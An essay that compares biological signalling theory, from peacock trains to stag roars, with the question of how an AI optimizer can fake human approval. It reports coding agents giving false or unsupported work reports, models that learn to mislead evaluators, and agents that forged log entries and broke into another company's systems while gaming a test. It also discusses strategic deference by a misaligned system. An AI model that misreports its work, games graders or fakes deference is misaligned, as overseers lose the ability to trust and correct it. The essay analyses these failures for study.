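# What makes an approval signal hard to fake for a capable optimizer

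## How approval can be faked

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. People rate answers, pick the better of two, or run tests on a program, and training makes the system more likely to produce whatever earned a good mark. A system can earn that mark by doing what the person wanted or by producing something that only looks right to the evaluator. Biologists study a similar problem in signalling theory. They try to explain why animals still respond to threats and courtship when the animal threatening a rival or courting a mate would often gain by exaggerating.

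*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem in software. It comes from a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. A user's server kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and told the user that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. But the routine discarded every database command it received, because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back and looked at the routine only after the user objected.

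If a reviewer with forty of these repairs to grade before lunch took the user's place, they might read the changed lines and the summary without restarting anything. They would pass this repair as they would a working one, because the edit is real and the explanation is fluent, even though the database doesn't work. Faking here means getting approval without the quality that the approval exists to reward. It doesn't imply intent, since the agent may well have "believed" its summary and the reviewer's pass would still be just as wrong.

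Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' claims more directly. It asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to take in, and then used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have read everything, and another 27.5% ended with no mention of the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour,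 so 67.9% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary work.

### Senders and receivers

In signalling theory, the agent is the sender, the reviewer is the receiver, and the hidden quality is whether the repair works. The receiver may respond to a signal or a cue. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) gives the usual definition of a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of others, evolved because of this effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A dog's bared teeth are a standard example. Dogs bare their teeth before biting, so animals that noticed this could flee in time. Selection on both sides then turned the bared teeth into a threat that dogs now display in contests.

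A cue informs an observer, though nothing shaped it to do so. The standard example, repeated in ethology.eu's *Signal and Cue*, is the carbon dioxide that a mosquito follows upwind to a mammal. The mammal gains nothing from this. Biologists call a shove coercion, rather than a signal or a cue, because it changes what the other animal does without that animal having evolved a response to shoves.

A signal is honest if it varies with the hidden quality closely enough for the receiver to do well by relying on it, regardless of the sender's character. For example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and a monkey that looks up when it hears the eagle call is usually right to do so.

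An agent's report fits the sender's half of the definition of a signal fairly well, because training shaped the report through its effect on evaluators. It fits the receiver's half less well, because reviewers learned to trust tidy summaries over years of dealing with human colleagues, not in response to the agent.

Some male spiders deceive females in much the way an agent deceives a reviewer with a false report. Males of *Pisaura mirabilis* court females with an insect wrapped in silk, but some wrap something inedible instead. Like an agent's fluent summary, the silk makes the receiver commit before finding out what is inside. *Worthless donations* (Albo, Winther and colleagues, 2011) found that males with worthless parcels mated about as successfully as males with food, while males with no parcel did worse. Females did break off sooner when the parcel was worthless, so those males transferred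 less sperm. In another species, *Paratrechalea ornata*, most gifts are worthless. *Females of a gift-giving spider do not trade sex for food gifts* (Pandulli-Alonso, Quaglia and Albo, 2017) put the share in nature at 70%, and *Beyond the prey* (Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues, 2022) reports that good and worthless gifts bring similar success and matings of similar length.

### From the act to the reward

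In broad outline, training on human feedback starts with people judging which of a model's outputs are good, or which of two is better. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The first model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this cycle many times. Where an automatic test is available, it can replace the reward model.

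The approval channel is the path from what the agent does to the number that training uses. It runs from the act to the evidence the evaluator sees, then to the evaluator's judgement, and then to the recorded reward. The act itself can be bad but not fake, since the agent either repaired the database or didn't, so any faking has to happen at a later stage.

Misleading evidence can produce false approval. An agent can invent the evidence, but in the cases Yang and colleagues collected, it was often real evidence about something else. One agent pushed a fix and announced that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check came from the older version, which was still running. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it had to work with, saw the plugin start in 19 milliseconds, and said that it should start normally, but it hung the next time the user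 tried it.

An optimizer can also fake approval by exploiting the limits of the evaluator's judgment, even when the evaluator has all the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could read the whole program and run it on their own tests. After the model was trained on a stand-in for human approval, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. Those programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled flow, so the students gave up on reading them and relied on tests, which the programs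 passed.

The stand-in explains much of this. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so in training they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This stand-in agreed with human verdicts almost as well as one human agreed with another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). When they rewarded full correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often when their programs were wrong. The experiment is now dated and used small models from 2023 and 2024, but few later experiments separate the goal, the hurried human judgement and the automatic score as clearly.

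Finally, approval can be faked in the record, when the recorded score differs from what any person would have given. Wen and colleagues recall a 2016 program that steered a boat in a video game and kept circling to hit the same target, because hits scored points. Anyone watching would have marked it down. They consider this kind of failure less dangerous than fooling the person, since people can reject a bad output once they look at it. A system with enough access could also overwrite the score directly. That would be closer to force than to signaling, because no receiver judges anything. Addictive drugs do something similar in the brain, according to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*: they act on the dopamine signal the brain uses to track value, without supplying any of the things that signal normally tracks.

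### Why a rewarded cue can stop informing

John and colleagues say that a measure comes under pressure to drift from its goal when both rewards or selection depend on the measure and there are ways to raise it that don't advance the goal. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty on rats and then, when the corpses piled up, only on rat tails. Soon there were tailless rats running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats.

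An optimizer, meaning a process that searches for whatever scores highest, can fake approval without any intent to deceive. Natural selection is one example. In many fish species, females prefer redder males, plausibly because the red comes from carotenoid pigments, which are associated with good condition. In some species, males have evolved a different red pigment that is possibly easier to make, and females can't always tell the two pigments apart.

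Drift is not inevitable, though. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, work out what should happen when females start choosing males by a trait that already goes with quality. Take tail length in a bird. Leaving females aside, a male of quality *q* has some best tail length for flying, *n*(*q*), which rises with quality along a line of slope β. Females see a tail of length *a* and treat its owner as if his quality were *p*. The male's fitness is

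w = exp(λp) × exp(−½ × ((a − n(q)) / σ)²)

where λ measures how much the females' opinion is worth to him and σ how cheaply he can depart from his best flying length. Every male above the lowest quality now does better with a tail somewhat too long for flying. But a weak male who copies a strong one has further to stretch, and so at equilibrium the tails still rank the males correctly. With λ and σ both set to 1, the excess length of high-quality males approaches 1/β: half a unit when the slope is 2, two units when it is 0.5, and no ceiling at all as the slope goes to zero. The weaker the original cue, the more everyone has to overdo it.

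A written claim, such as "The tables now exist," takes no more effort to produce when it is false. Such claims may once have been a good cue that the work was done, and Smyth and colleagues suggest how they could have become unreliable. On easy tasks, a model does the work and reports it accurately, but as tasks get longer, the work takes more effort while the claim does not. They have not tested this as an explanation of their own results.

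Logs of what an agent did look safer, but they are informative only as long as they remain a cue, meaning that the agent doesn't shape them to influence the reader. Smyth and colleagues used logs as their ground truth. They cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Those agents expected the scorer to read their logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of forged tool calls, which are records of actions the agents had not taken.

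### What might keep a signal honest

If all easily produced signals became unreliable this way, animals would have stopped responding to them long ago. Biologists have proposed several reasons why animals still respond, and Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, warns against assuming that a signal's honesty always comes from the burden it places on the sender. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as a vervet monkey and the relatives it warns do. Faking may harm a cheat more than it helps; Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, that signals are reliable because they burden the sender, is the famous and long-contested version of this idea. A physical or logical limit may make the signal impossible to fake, as with the bare skin of a red jungle fowl, which seems to show how well the bird resists parasites. Receivers may punish the bluffers they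 catch. They may also check in ways that the sender cannot predict, so that no single forgery works every time.

Each of these could in principle hold for an AI system, but two differences from animals get in the way.

Training penalizes a model only for effects that lower its objective, the number the training algorithm pushes up. Natural selection doesn't need anyone to specify the penalty. The male spider with the worthless parcel transfers less sperm, which reduces the number of his descendants. With false work reports, Yang and colleagues found that once a user had challenged one, sorting it out took 4.3 further user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. That burden fell on the user, and it doesn't lower the model's reward unless a developer has built in a penalty for it. Training may even penalize honesty, since an evaluator may mark a report that admits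 to unread files below one that claims to have covered everything.

The other difference is that animal receivers evolve. Those that lose by believing a signal leave fewer offspring, and over generations receivers develop what *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* calls "sales resistance". John and colleagues likewise expect less drift wherever the judge is also under selection. By contrast, a model in training may get millions of scored attempts against an evaluator that hardly changes. In the programming experiment, each problem kept the same pair of tests throughout.

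Developers can and do change the evaluator between models. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI traced to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet Smyth and colleagues found that when these models left a file review incomplete, they were misleading 93.6% of the time. The change did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. Smyth and colleagues did not run o3 on the same files, so there is no earlier result to compare.

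## Costly displays: the peacock's train and the job application

Developers who train a model to admit failure are trying to make a false report earn less reward than a true one. The handicap principle goes further. It is the idea that a signal can be trusted because it burdens the sender.

### Zahavi's test

Darwin argued that the peacock's train evolved because peahens preferred it, but he didn't explain why they did. Ronald Fisher proposed in 1930 that showy traits had once correlated with quality, and that the preference for them then reinforced itself because females who chose attractive males had attractive sons. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, doubted that this could last. He argued that females usually judge males by several traits at once, so a female who kept relying on a trait that no longer tracked quality would end up with a worse mate than her rivals.

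He proposed instead that the train works as a signal because it makes survival harder. Brilliant feathers make the peacock easier for predators to see, and long ones may make it harder to escape. A male who survives with such a train has passed a test, and a bigger train makes the test harder. Weak males with big trains mostly die, so the average quality of the surviving males rises with the size of the train.

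Zahavi admitted that the train is a burden on the peahen too. She would do better with an equally good male who had no train, if she could identify him. The test benefits her only while she gains more from being sure of her mate's quality than she loses by taking a handicapped one. He also expected the handicap to test an ability that matters to the female. Kittiwakes, for example, fight fiercely over the centre of a nesting colony even though many well-protected sites are empty. Zahavi thought the fight had become a test because birds in a colony must also compete with one another for food.

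A test also saves time. Northern ducks have a short breeding season and striking males, whereas warblers whose sexes look alike take longer to pair, perhaps because a female has to watch a drab male longer to judge his quality. A reviewer with forty repairs to grade in a morning also needs a way to judge quickly. Zahavi offered all these cases as possibilities and said that none of them proved the principle.

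### Grafen's model

In Zahavi's 1975 argument, a display indicates quality because weaker males that carry it are more likely to die. In 1977 he added a different idea, that males adjust their display to their own condition. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, treat this as a separate hypothesis and consider it the one that Grafen (1990) formalized mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*.

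Each male in Grafen's model has a quality *q*, which he can't change and females can't see. He displays at some level *a*, from which females form an estimate *p* of his quality. A male strategy is a rule that sets a display level for every quality, and a female strategy is a rule that sets an estimate for every display level. Natural selection shapes both rules, so the animals don't have to reason about them. A female loses fitness whenever her estimate is too high or too low. A male's fitness, w(*a*, *p*, *q*), falls as he displays more and rises as the females' estimate of him rises. Grafen looked for a pair of rules that neither sex could improve on while the other kept its own.

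He found that such a pair exists if one further condition holds. The fitness a male loses by displaying slightly more, divided by the fitness he gains when females think slightly better of him, must be smaller for better males.

Grafen's own example is

w = p^r × q^a

Here *q* is a male's chance of surviving with the minimum display, *a* = 1, and *r* sets how strongly his number of mates depends on what females think of him. A larger display raises *q* to a higher power, which shrinks a small chance of survival by a much larger factor than a large one. Suppose the worst male has *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 3. In Grafen's solution, a male with *q* = 0.4 then displays at about 2.7 and has an 8.5% chance of surviving, while a male with *q* = 0.8 displays at about 6.9 and has a 21% chance. If the weaker male copied the stronger one, females would believe his *q* was 0.8 and he would have eight times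 as many mates if he survived. But his chance of surviving would fall below 0.2%, and his fitness would fall to about a sixth of what he gets by displaying honestly.

The stronger male's display also greatly reduces his chance of surviving, which would have been 80% with the minimum display. He can't display less without females taking him for a weaker male, since the males just below him are displaying hard to distinguish themselves from those below them. In this example, the display of good males grows without limit as the quality of the worst male approaches zero.

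Grafen also proved the converse within his model. If females rely on a display in a stable system and better males display more, then the display must be honest and costly, and it must cost worse males more at the margin. He concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap" and that Zahavi had been right. He limited this conclusion to persuasion, where the sender gains from being overrated. Worker bees that have the same parents and the same interests in the hive can inform one another without costly signals.

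Before 1990, many biologists thought the handicap principle was illogical. According to Penn and Számadó, it then became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals. Other fields borrowed it to explain generosity, risk-taking and religious ritual.

### The cost of cheating

The weaker male in Grafen's example doesn't fake, because his own survival would collapse if he displayed at 6.9. The 59 percentage points of survival that the stronger male gives up don't affect that choice. Both losses occur in Grafen's formula because it applies the same rule to both males, but only the loss the weaker male would suffer by faking is needed to keep the signal honest.

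Peter Hurd published a model with this implication in 1995, and Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom published another in 2001. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, draw on both to argue that biologists should drop the handicap principle. In their account, honesty depends on a differential trade-off, meaning that signalling more strongly must bring a net benefit to a high-quality sender but not to a low-quality one.

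Suppose approval is worth 10 points to any sender, and signalling takes 3 points from an honest sender and 12 from a faker. The honest sender gains 7 overall and a faker would lose 2, so only honest senders signal. If signalling took nothing from the honest sender, she would gain 10, but a faker would still lose 2, so the signal would be just as reliable. The same is true if she enjoys signalling and gains points from the act itself. A pupil who tells his parents about a good grade is in roughly this position. He loses nothing by telling them and may enjoy it, and they have reason to believe him as long as inventing a grade would leave him worse off than reporting a real one.

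If the original costs are halved, honest signalling costs 1.5 and faking costs 6. Faking still costs four times as much as honesty, but it now costs less than the approval is worth, so a faker whom the receiver believes comes out 4 ahead. Such a faker would also come out ahead at the original costs if the value of approval rose from 10 to 13.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general version. A sender of quality *q* asks for an amount *z* of whatever the receiver can give, such as food for a chick. The sender's benefit from receiving it is *B*. Call ẑ the amount that the receiver does best to give a sender of that quality. Left alone, the sender would usually want a different amount, so something has to change its payoffs until ẑ is the best request for the sender too. When costs and benefits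 simply add up, that something has the form

T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ) × (z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε) × (z − ẑ)² + …

The first term, D(q), is what an honest sender pays or gains by asking for exactly ẑ. A negative D(q) means that honest signalling is costly, zero means that it is free, and a positive value means that it is a pleasure or a profit in itself. The second term cancels the slope of the benefit at ẑ, written B′(ẑ), so that asking for slightly more no longer brings a gain. The third cancels the way the benefit curves, B″(ẑ), and then takes off a bit extra, ε, which must be greater than zero. Without that extra, the honest request could be no better than its neighbours. The dots stand for further terms that the conditions for honesty leave open. Adding T to B makes most of this disappear, and close to ẑ the sender's fitness is

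B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε × (z − ẑ)²

A sender who requests more or less than the honest amount loses ε times the square of the difference. D(q) changes the payoff from every request equally for senders of quality q, so it can take any value without changing which request is best for them.

In Grafen's model, survival multiplies mating success and D(q) also appears in the later terms, so the terms are no longer independent. Számadó and colleagues still found honest equilibria in which signals cost the signaller nothing or even benefit it. They trace Grafen's positive costs to two extra assumptions: that more display always costs more, and that the lowest-quality males don't display and bear no cost. Both may well be true of many animals, but honest signalling doesn't require them.

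The formula describes only small departures from the honest request. This limit matters for capable optimizers because a sender who tells a big lie may be far from ẑ, where the outcome depends on the open terms.

Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement and in which males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones. The take-off result is weaker evidence than it looks. Grafen warned in 1990 against testing his theory by comparing males this way, because better males have bigger displays and may do better despite them.

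### A game with students

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Flóra Samu and Károly Takács tested the two accounts against each other in a laboratory. They had 196 students in Budapest play a 20-round game. In each round, a computer assigned every sender a high or low quality. The sender picked one of two meaningless symbols, and the receiver, who saw only the symbol, decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. The receiver succeeded by giving the prize to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one, and both players then learned the truth.

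The experimenters had high-quality senders pay 100 forints for the stronger symbol, pay nothing, or receive 100. They separately varied how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one. The difference was zero, 1,500 forints for everybody, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and only 200 for high-quality senders. In the last case, the prize covered the difference only for high-quality senders. Combining these payments and price differences gave nine treatments, and each group of students played three.

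The amount honest senders paid made no significant difference to how often signals were honest, which was 60% of the time when they paid, 57% when they paid nothing and 59% when they got a bonus. The price difference mattered much more. The share of honest signals rose from 49% with no difference to 56% when the difference was the same for everybody and 71% when it depended on quality. Receivers gained less from this than one might expect, making the right decision 58% of the time in the 71% condition, compared with 50% by guessing.

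This supports the trade-off account, but the experiment didn't test a cost to honest senders as large as the peacock's train. The charge and the bonus were only 200 forints apart, while a low-quality sender faced an extra 1,500 for faking. The experiment therefore shows that a small cost to honest senders is unnecessary, but provides little evidence about a large one. Old habits or confusion also kept the game well short of full honesty. By the last rounds, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger symbol when it was clearly in their interest.

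### Is this still costly signalling?

Defenders of costly signalling theory can accept nearly all of this. Biernaskie and two co-authors wrote in 2014 that the potential cost of faking is the fundamental part of the theory, whether or not honest senders bear any cost. Számadó, Zachar and Penn quote this passage to criticize it. Biernaskie and colleagues added in 2018 that the same general theory explains both extravagant signals and those with effectively no cost, and that the difference lies in how the trait started out, which they illustrate with the bird tails in their model. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) states even the handicap hypothesis in a mild form, as the claim that high-quality individuals can more easily bear the survival costs of a signal.

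So much of the quarrel is about a name, but the two sides also expect to find different things in nature. Zahavi came to argue that signals must be wasteful, whereas Számadó, Zachar and Penn expect selection to make honest signals efficient. They also count physical limits and social punishment as trade-offs, and so as part of the same theory. For someone designing an approval channel, the common ground is more useful than the dispute. Faking has to put the faker at a disadvantage, and there's no point in burdening honest work as well.

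### When faking pays

Halving the costs in the worked example made faking profitable, but only against a receiver who believes every signal, and receivers can become choosier. If some senders then signal only some of the time, game theorists call the result a hybrid equilibrium, in which the signal is partly honest.

Suppose that a quarter of senders are good, and that a receiver gains as much by approving a good one as she loses by approving a bad one. Faking costs 6, honest signalling costs 1.5, and approval is worth 10. If every bad sender faked, only one signal in four would be true and she would stop approving. If none did, she would approve every signal and faking would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, a third of the bad senders fake. Half of all signals are then true, so she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and she approves 60% of them. A 60% chance of approval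 is worth 6, so a faker breaks even and a good sender gains 4.5 on average.

In this game, easier faking harms good senders but leaves the signal as informative as before. If faking lowered a bad sender's payoff by only 1 and honest signalling lowered a good sender's by 0.25, the same third of bad senders would fake, but the receiver would have to turn down nine signals in ten to keep the rest from faking too. Most good senders would then go without approval.

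None of this works unless the receiver withholds approval from some signals. If the receiver approves every signal, all the bad senders fake, and three in four signals are false. A reward model that developers train once and then leave unchanged is much closer to that receiver than to a selective one.

People sometimes reach the partly honest state. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* cites a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which senders and receivers with conflicting interests developed signals that were informative some of the time.

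### Job applications after ChatGPT

Language models have made it easier to produce a well-written application, a signal employers long relied on. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, describe such writing as a "mental proof", an observable act that certifies a hidden fact about somebody's mind. Their main example is an apology. A good one takes thought, which suggests that the writer cares, and an understanding of what went wrong. They cite an experiment in which people rated an apology as less sincere if its writer had relied heavily on AI, but didn't mind help with spelling and grammar.

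A letter to an employer can likewise show both interest and knowledge. Suppose some applicants used to find such a letter hard to write and others found it easy. If a language model reduces the effort to the same level for all of them, Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue, employers can no longer use the letter to tell them apart. If it halves everyone's effort, some difference remains, and the signal keeps some of its power. The worked example fits this, since with faking at 6 and honesty at 1.5, the signal still separates the two groups completely when approval is worth more than 1.5 and less than 6. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the most harm to people who have no other way to prove themselves, such as a student from a country without a working accreditation system who writes to a professor abroad.

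*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this in a real market, using Freelancer.com's internal database. Employers on the site post short jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, posted from January 2021 to July 2024 with budgets between $30 and $250. Galdin and Silbert split the sample at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

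To measure the signal, they had a language model grade how closely each proposal engaged with the particular job, and they adjusted the scores for text the freelancer had pasted from other proposals. On a small test set, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and the application.

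Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 price cut, when the average bid was $149. Tailoring was also correlated with effort, and effort with successfully completing the job. Yet the average application took less than a minute and a half, which is very little effort compared with growing a peacock's train. In Galdin and Silbert's model, tailoring was informative because able freelancers found it easier, which is the differential trade-off again.

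After ChatGPT's release, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job. The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals that took more effort had previously been more tailored, but among those written with the tool, they were less so. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

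Grafen had described this problem in the abstract. If his model includes some males for whom display is less of a burden than it is for others of the same quality, those males will look better than they are. While they are few, females can allow for them, and the cheats only make the signal less reliable. Too many of them will disrupt the whole system. On Freelancer.com, 14% of the later applications used the site's own tool, but Galdin and Silbert could not count the ones that freelancers wrote with ChatGPT outside the site.

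To estimate the effect on who gets hired, they fitted their model to data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without written signals. Employers in the simulation hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and freelancers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics couldn't replace the written signals, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage once employers chose mainly on price. Wages fell by 5%, and employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for weaker workers.

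The 19% and 14% come from a simulation of what would happen if writing carried no information and nothing else changed, but language models have also changed how well freelancers can code. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and agree that cover letters became less informative, but they found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. Steady matching rates are compatible with the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. Steady wages fit it less well. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, which is close to the simulated drop, but a raw comparison of two periods can't show the cause. The evidence that the signal weakened is much firmer than the estimate of how that affected hiring.

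### What could cost a faking AI system more?

Computing effort usually doesn't work as a signal the way a peacock's train does. A male in Grafen's model can't change his quality, so he can only choose how much to display. An agent reviewing files can also skip the work and claim to have done it, so being honest takes more computation than faking. The exception is when a convincing fake is harder to produce than the real work, which may be true on easy tasks and where the evaluator's checks are very good.

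A penalty can also make faking a losing choice. Suppose that approval is worth 10, that writing a false report takes effort worth 1, and that the developer checks one report in five and catches every fake it checks. A faker who is caught gets no approval and receives a penalty. The faker escapes four times in five, so faking gains 8 on average, or 7 after subtracting the effort, and the penalty has to be larger than 35 to outweigh that gain. Honest agents lose nothing under this arrangement unless a check wrongly condemns them, so it resembles the free honest signal in the worked example. But the arrangement depends on how well the check can tell real work from fake. If it catches only half of the fakes it examines, the penalty has to exceed 80.

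The penalty also has to arrive while the signaller still has something to lose. Számadó, Zachar and Penn expect animals with poor chances of survival to invest more in courtship, because they no longer face the usual trade-off with survival. Many studies, though not all, have found this. Similarly, if a developer discovers a false report after the training update has gone through, the discovery can't affect that update, though the developer can feed it back into later training.

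All of this concerns single pieces of work. It's harder to see what could signal that a system has the aims its developers want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who approach AI alignment through the economics of contracts, have suggested that a willingness to seek human input could be such a signal. Grafen's condition shows why it might work. An aligned system should lose little from human correction beyond some delay, because correction moves it closer to its own goal. A system with different aims could lose the thing it was pursuing, and if so, it gives up more by asking than an aligned system does.

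However, a strategic system with other aims could also ask for input. Deferring for a while benefits such a system if people's trust will be worth more to it later than the decisions it gives up now. Training could also produce the habit without the motive, since evaluators who reward questions will get more of them from any model. On minor matters, any system gives up almost nothing by deferring, so its deference is not evidence of its aims.

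Zahavi expected a useful handicap to test the quality that the chooser cares about. For deference, that would mean testing decisions where a misaligned system would lose more by deferring than it could ever gain from being trusted. To pick those decisions, developers would need to know roughly what such a system's goals were. A wrong guess about the system would also do the most harm in those decisions.

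## Stag roars and wasp faces: physical limits and punishment

Penalties and burdens keep a signal honest by making it not worth faking. Other signals are honest simply because a sender without the right quality can't produce them. Biologists call such a signal an index. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) retells an example from John Maynard Smith and David Harper. When two funnelweb spiders dispute a web, they pluck it, and how hard a spider can shake the web depends on the spider's size. If the rival is more than 10% bigger, the smaller spider leaves without a fight. Plucking takes hardly any energy, so its reliability can't come from a burden on the sender.

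Maynard Smith and Harper suggested that a red deer stag's roar might also be an index. This case is less clear because stags make themselves sound larger than they are, but other deer can still tell from the roar which stag is bigger.

### How a roar gives away size

In the autumn rut, stags gather groups of hinds and roar at rivals. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, and the rate of vibration sets the pitch of the roar. The sound then travels through the throat and mouth, called the vocal tract. The air in the tract has resonances, called formants, which let some frequencies through and damp the ones in between. Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, compare the effect to playing the same note on a violin and a cello. The cello sounds darker because its larger body has lower resonances.

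The formants depend on the length of the tract. Suppose that the tract is a plain tube of length L, closed at the vocal folds and open at the mouth, and that sound travels through it at a speed c of about 350 metres per second. The formants then lie at

c/4L, 3c/4L, 5c/4L, …

and the gap between one formant and the next is

ΔF = c / 2L

The first three formants of a 50 cm tube are at 175, 525 and 875 Hz, which are 350 Hz apart. In a 70 cm tube they fall to 125, 375 and 625 Hz, which are 250 Hz apart. The same formula gives a tube's length from the gap between its formants. Passilongo, Reby and colleagues (2013), in *Roaring High and Low*, recorded Iberian stags, measured the first eight formants of their roars, and calculated the length of the vocal tract from the average gap. They needed several formants because a real throat is not a uniform tube, so any single formant may differ from the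 formula's prediction.

Pitch is a poor clue to size, though it looks like the more obvious one. In adult stags, neither the length of the vocal folds nor the pitch of the roar correlates with body weight. Corsican red deer weigh about 88 kg, compared with 121 kg for Scottish ones, yet Passilongo and colleagues give the average pitch of Corsican roars as 30 Hz, far below the 112 Hz of Scottish roars. Male koalas have an extra pair of vocal folds outside the larynx. According to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, these give them the pitch expected of an animal the size of an elephant.

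An animal can't freely lengthen its throat. *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* (Reby and McComb) analysed the roars of red deer stags for clues to age and weight. Later work treats the lowest formants a stag reaches during a roar as a reliable guide to his size, though that reliability is relative. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* (Pisanski and Reby, 2021) found that, among people of the same sex, formants in ordinary speech accounted for 14% to 40% of the variation in height, while pitch accounted for less than 3%.

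A correlation doesn't show that deer use it. To test that, researchers alter only one property of a recorded roar and play the result to deer through a loudspeaker. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?* (Garcia, Charlton and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test of pitch on eight stags in Richmond Park, London. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials, roared back in 30 and walked towards it in 16, but their responses didn't differ significantly between roars with a pitch of 70 Hz and those with a pitch of 160 Hz. Eight stags are too few to rule out a small effect. In earlier experiments, though, stags responded more strongly to roars with lower formants, which imitated a larger rival.

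Hinds listen for formants as well. In an experiment described by the University of Sussex (2007), two loudspeakers played roars that differed only in their formants, and hinds in heat preferred the larger-sounding male. This preference benefits them because larger males father larger, more competitive offspring. Unlike stags, hinds in heat also prefer a higher pitch, possibly because it takes more air pressure, and so more effort, to produce.

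### Exaggerating up to a limit

Some deer, like humans, have a larynx low in the throat. Fitch and David Reby discovered this in 2001, to Fitch's surprise, as he recalls in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*. People had long thought that only humans had a low larynx and that it had evolved for speech. A roaring stag pulls his larynx down further still, as far as his breastbone. This stretches the vocal tract, lowers the formants and makes him sound larger. Male fallow deer do the same when they groan, lengthening the tract by 52% on average, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*.

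If three fallow bucks had vocal tracts measuring 30, 33 and 36 cm at rest (invented lengths) and each stretched its tract by 52%, the tracts would reach about 46, 50 and 55 cm, and the formants in their groans would be spaced 384, 349 and 320 Hz apart, respectively. All three would sound much larger than they are, but a listener could still rank them correctly by size. A listener that had only ever heard stretched groans would have no reason to be misled.

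No buck can stop lengthening his vocal tract when he groans. If the largest groaned with his tract at its resting length of 36 cm, he would sound smaller than his smallest rival. The males in Grafen's model face the same constraint.

The order stays the same because the larynx can't go past the breastbone, and a bigger deer can pull it further before it gets there. If the smallest buck inherited an anatomical change that let him stretch his vocal tract by 90%, he would reach 57 cm and sound larger than either of the others. Rivals would back down from fights they could win, he would father more young, and the change would spread. While only some bucks had it, a deep groan could mean either a large buck or a buck with the new throat, and listeners who relied on it would do worse than before. Once every buck had it, the order of their groans would match their sizes again, though they would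 all sound bigger than before.

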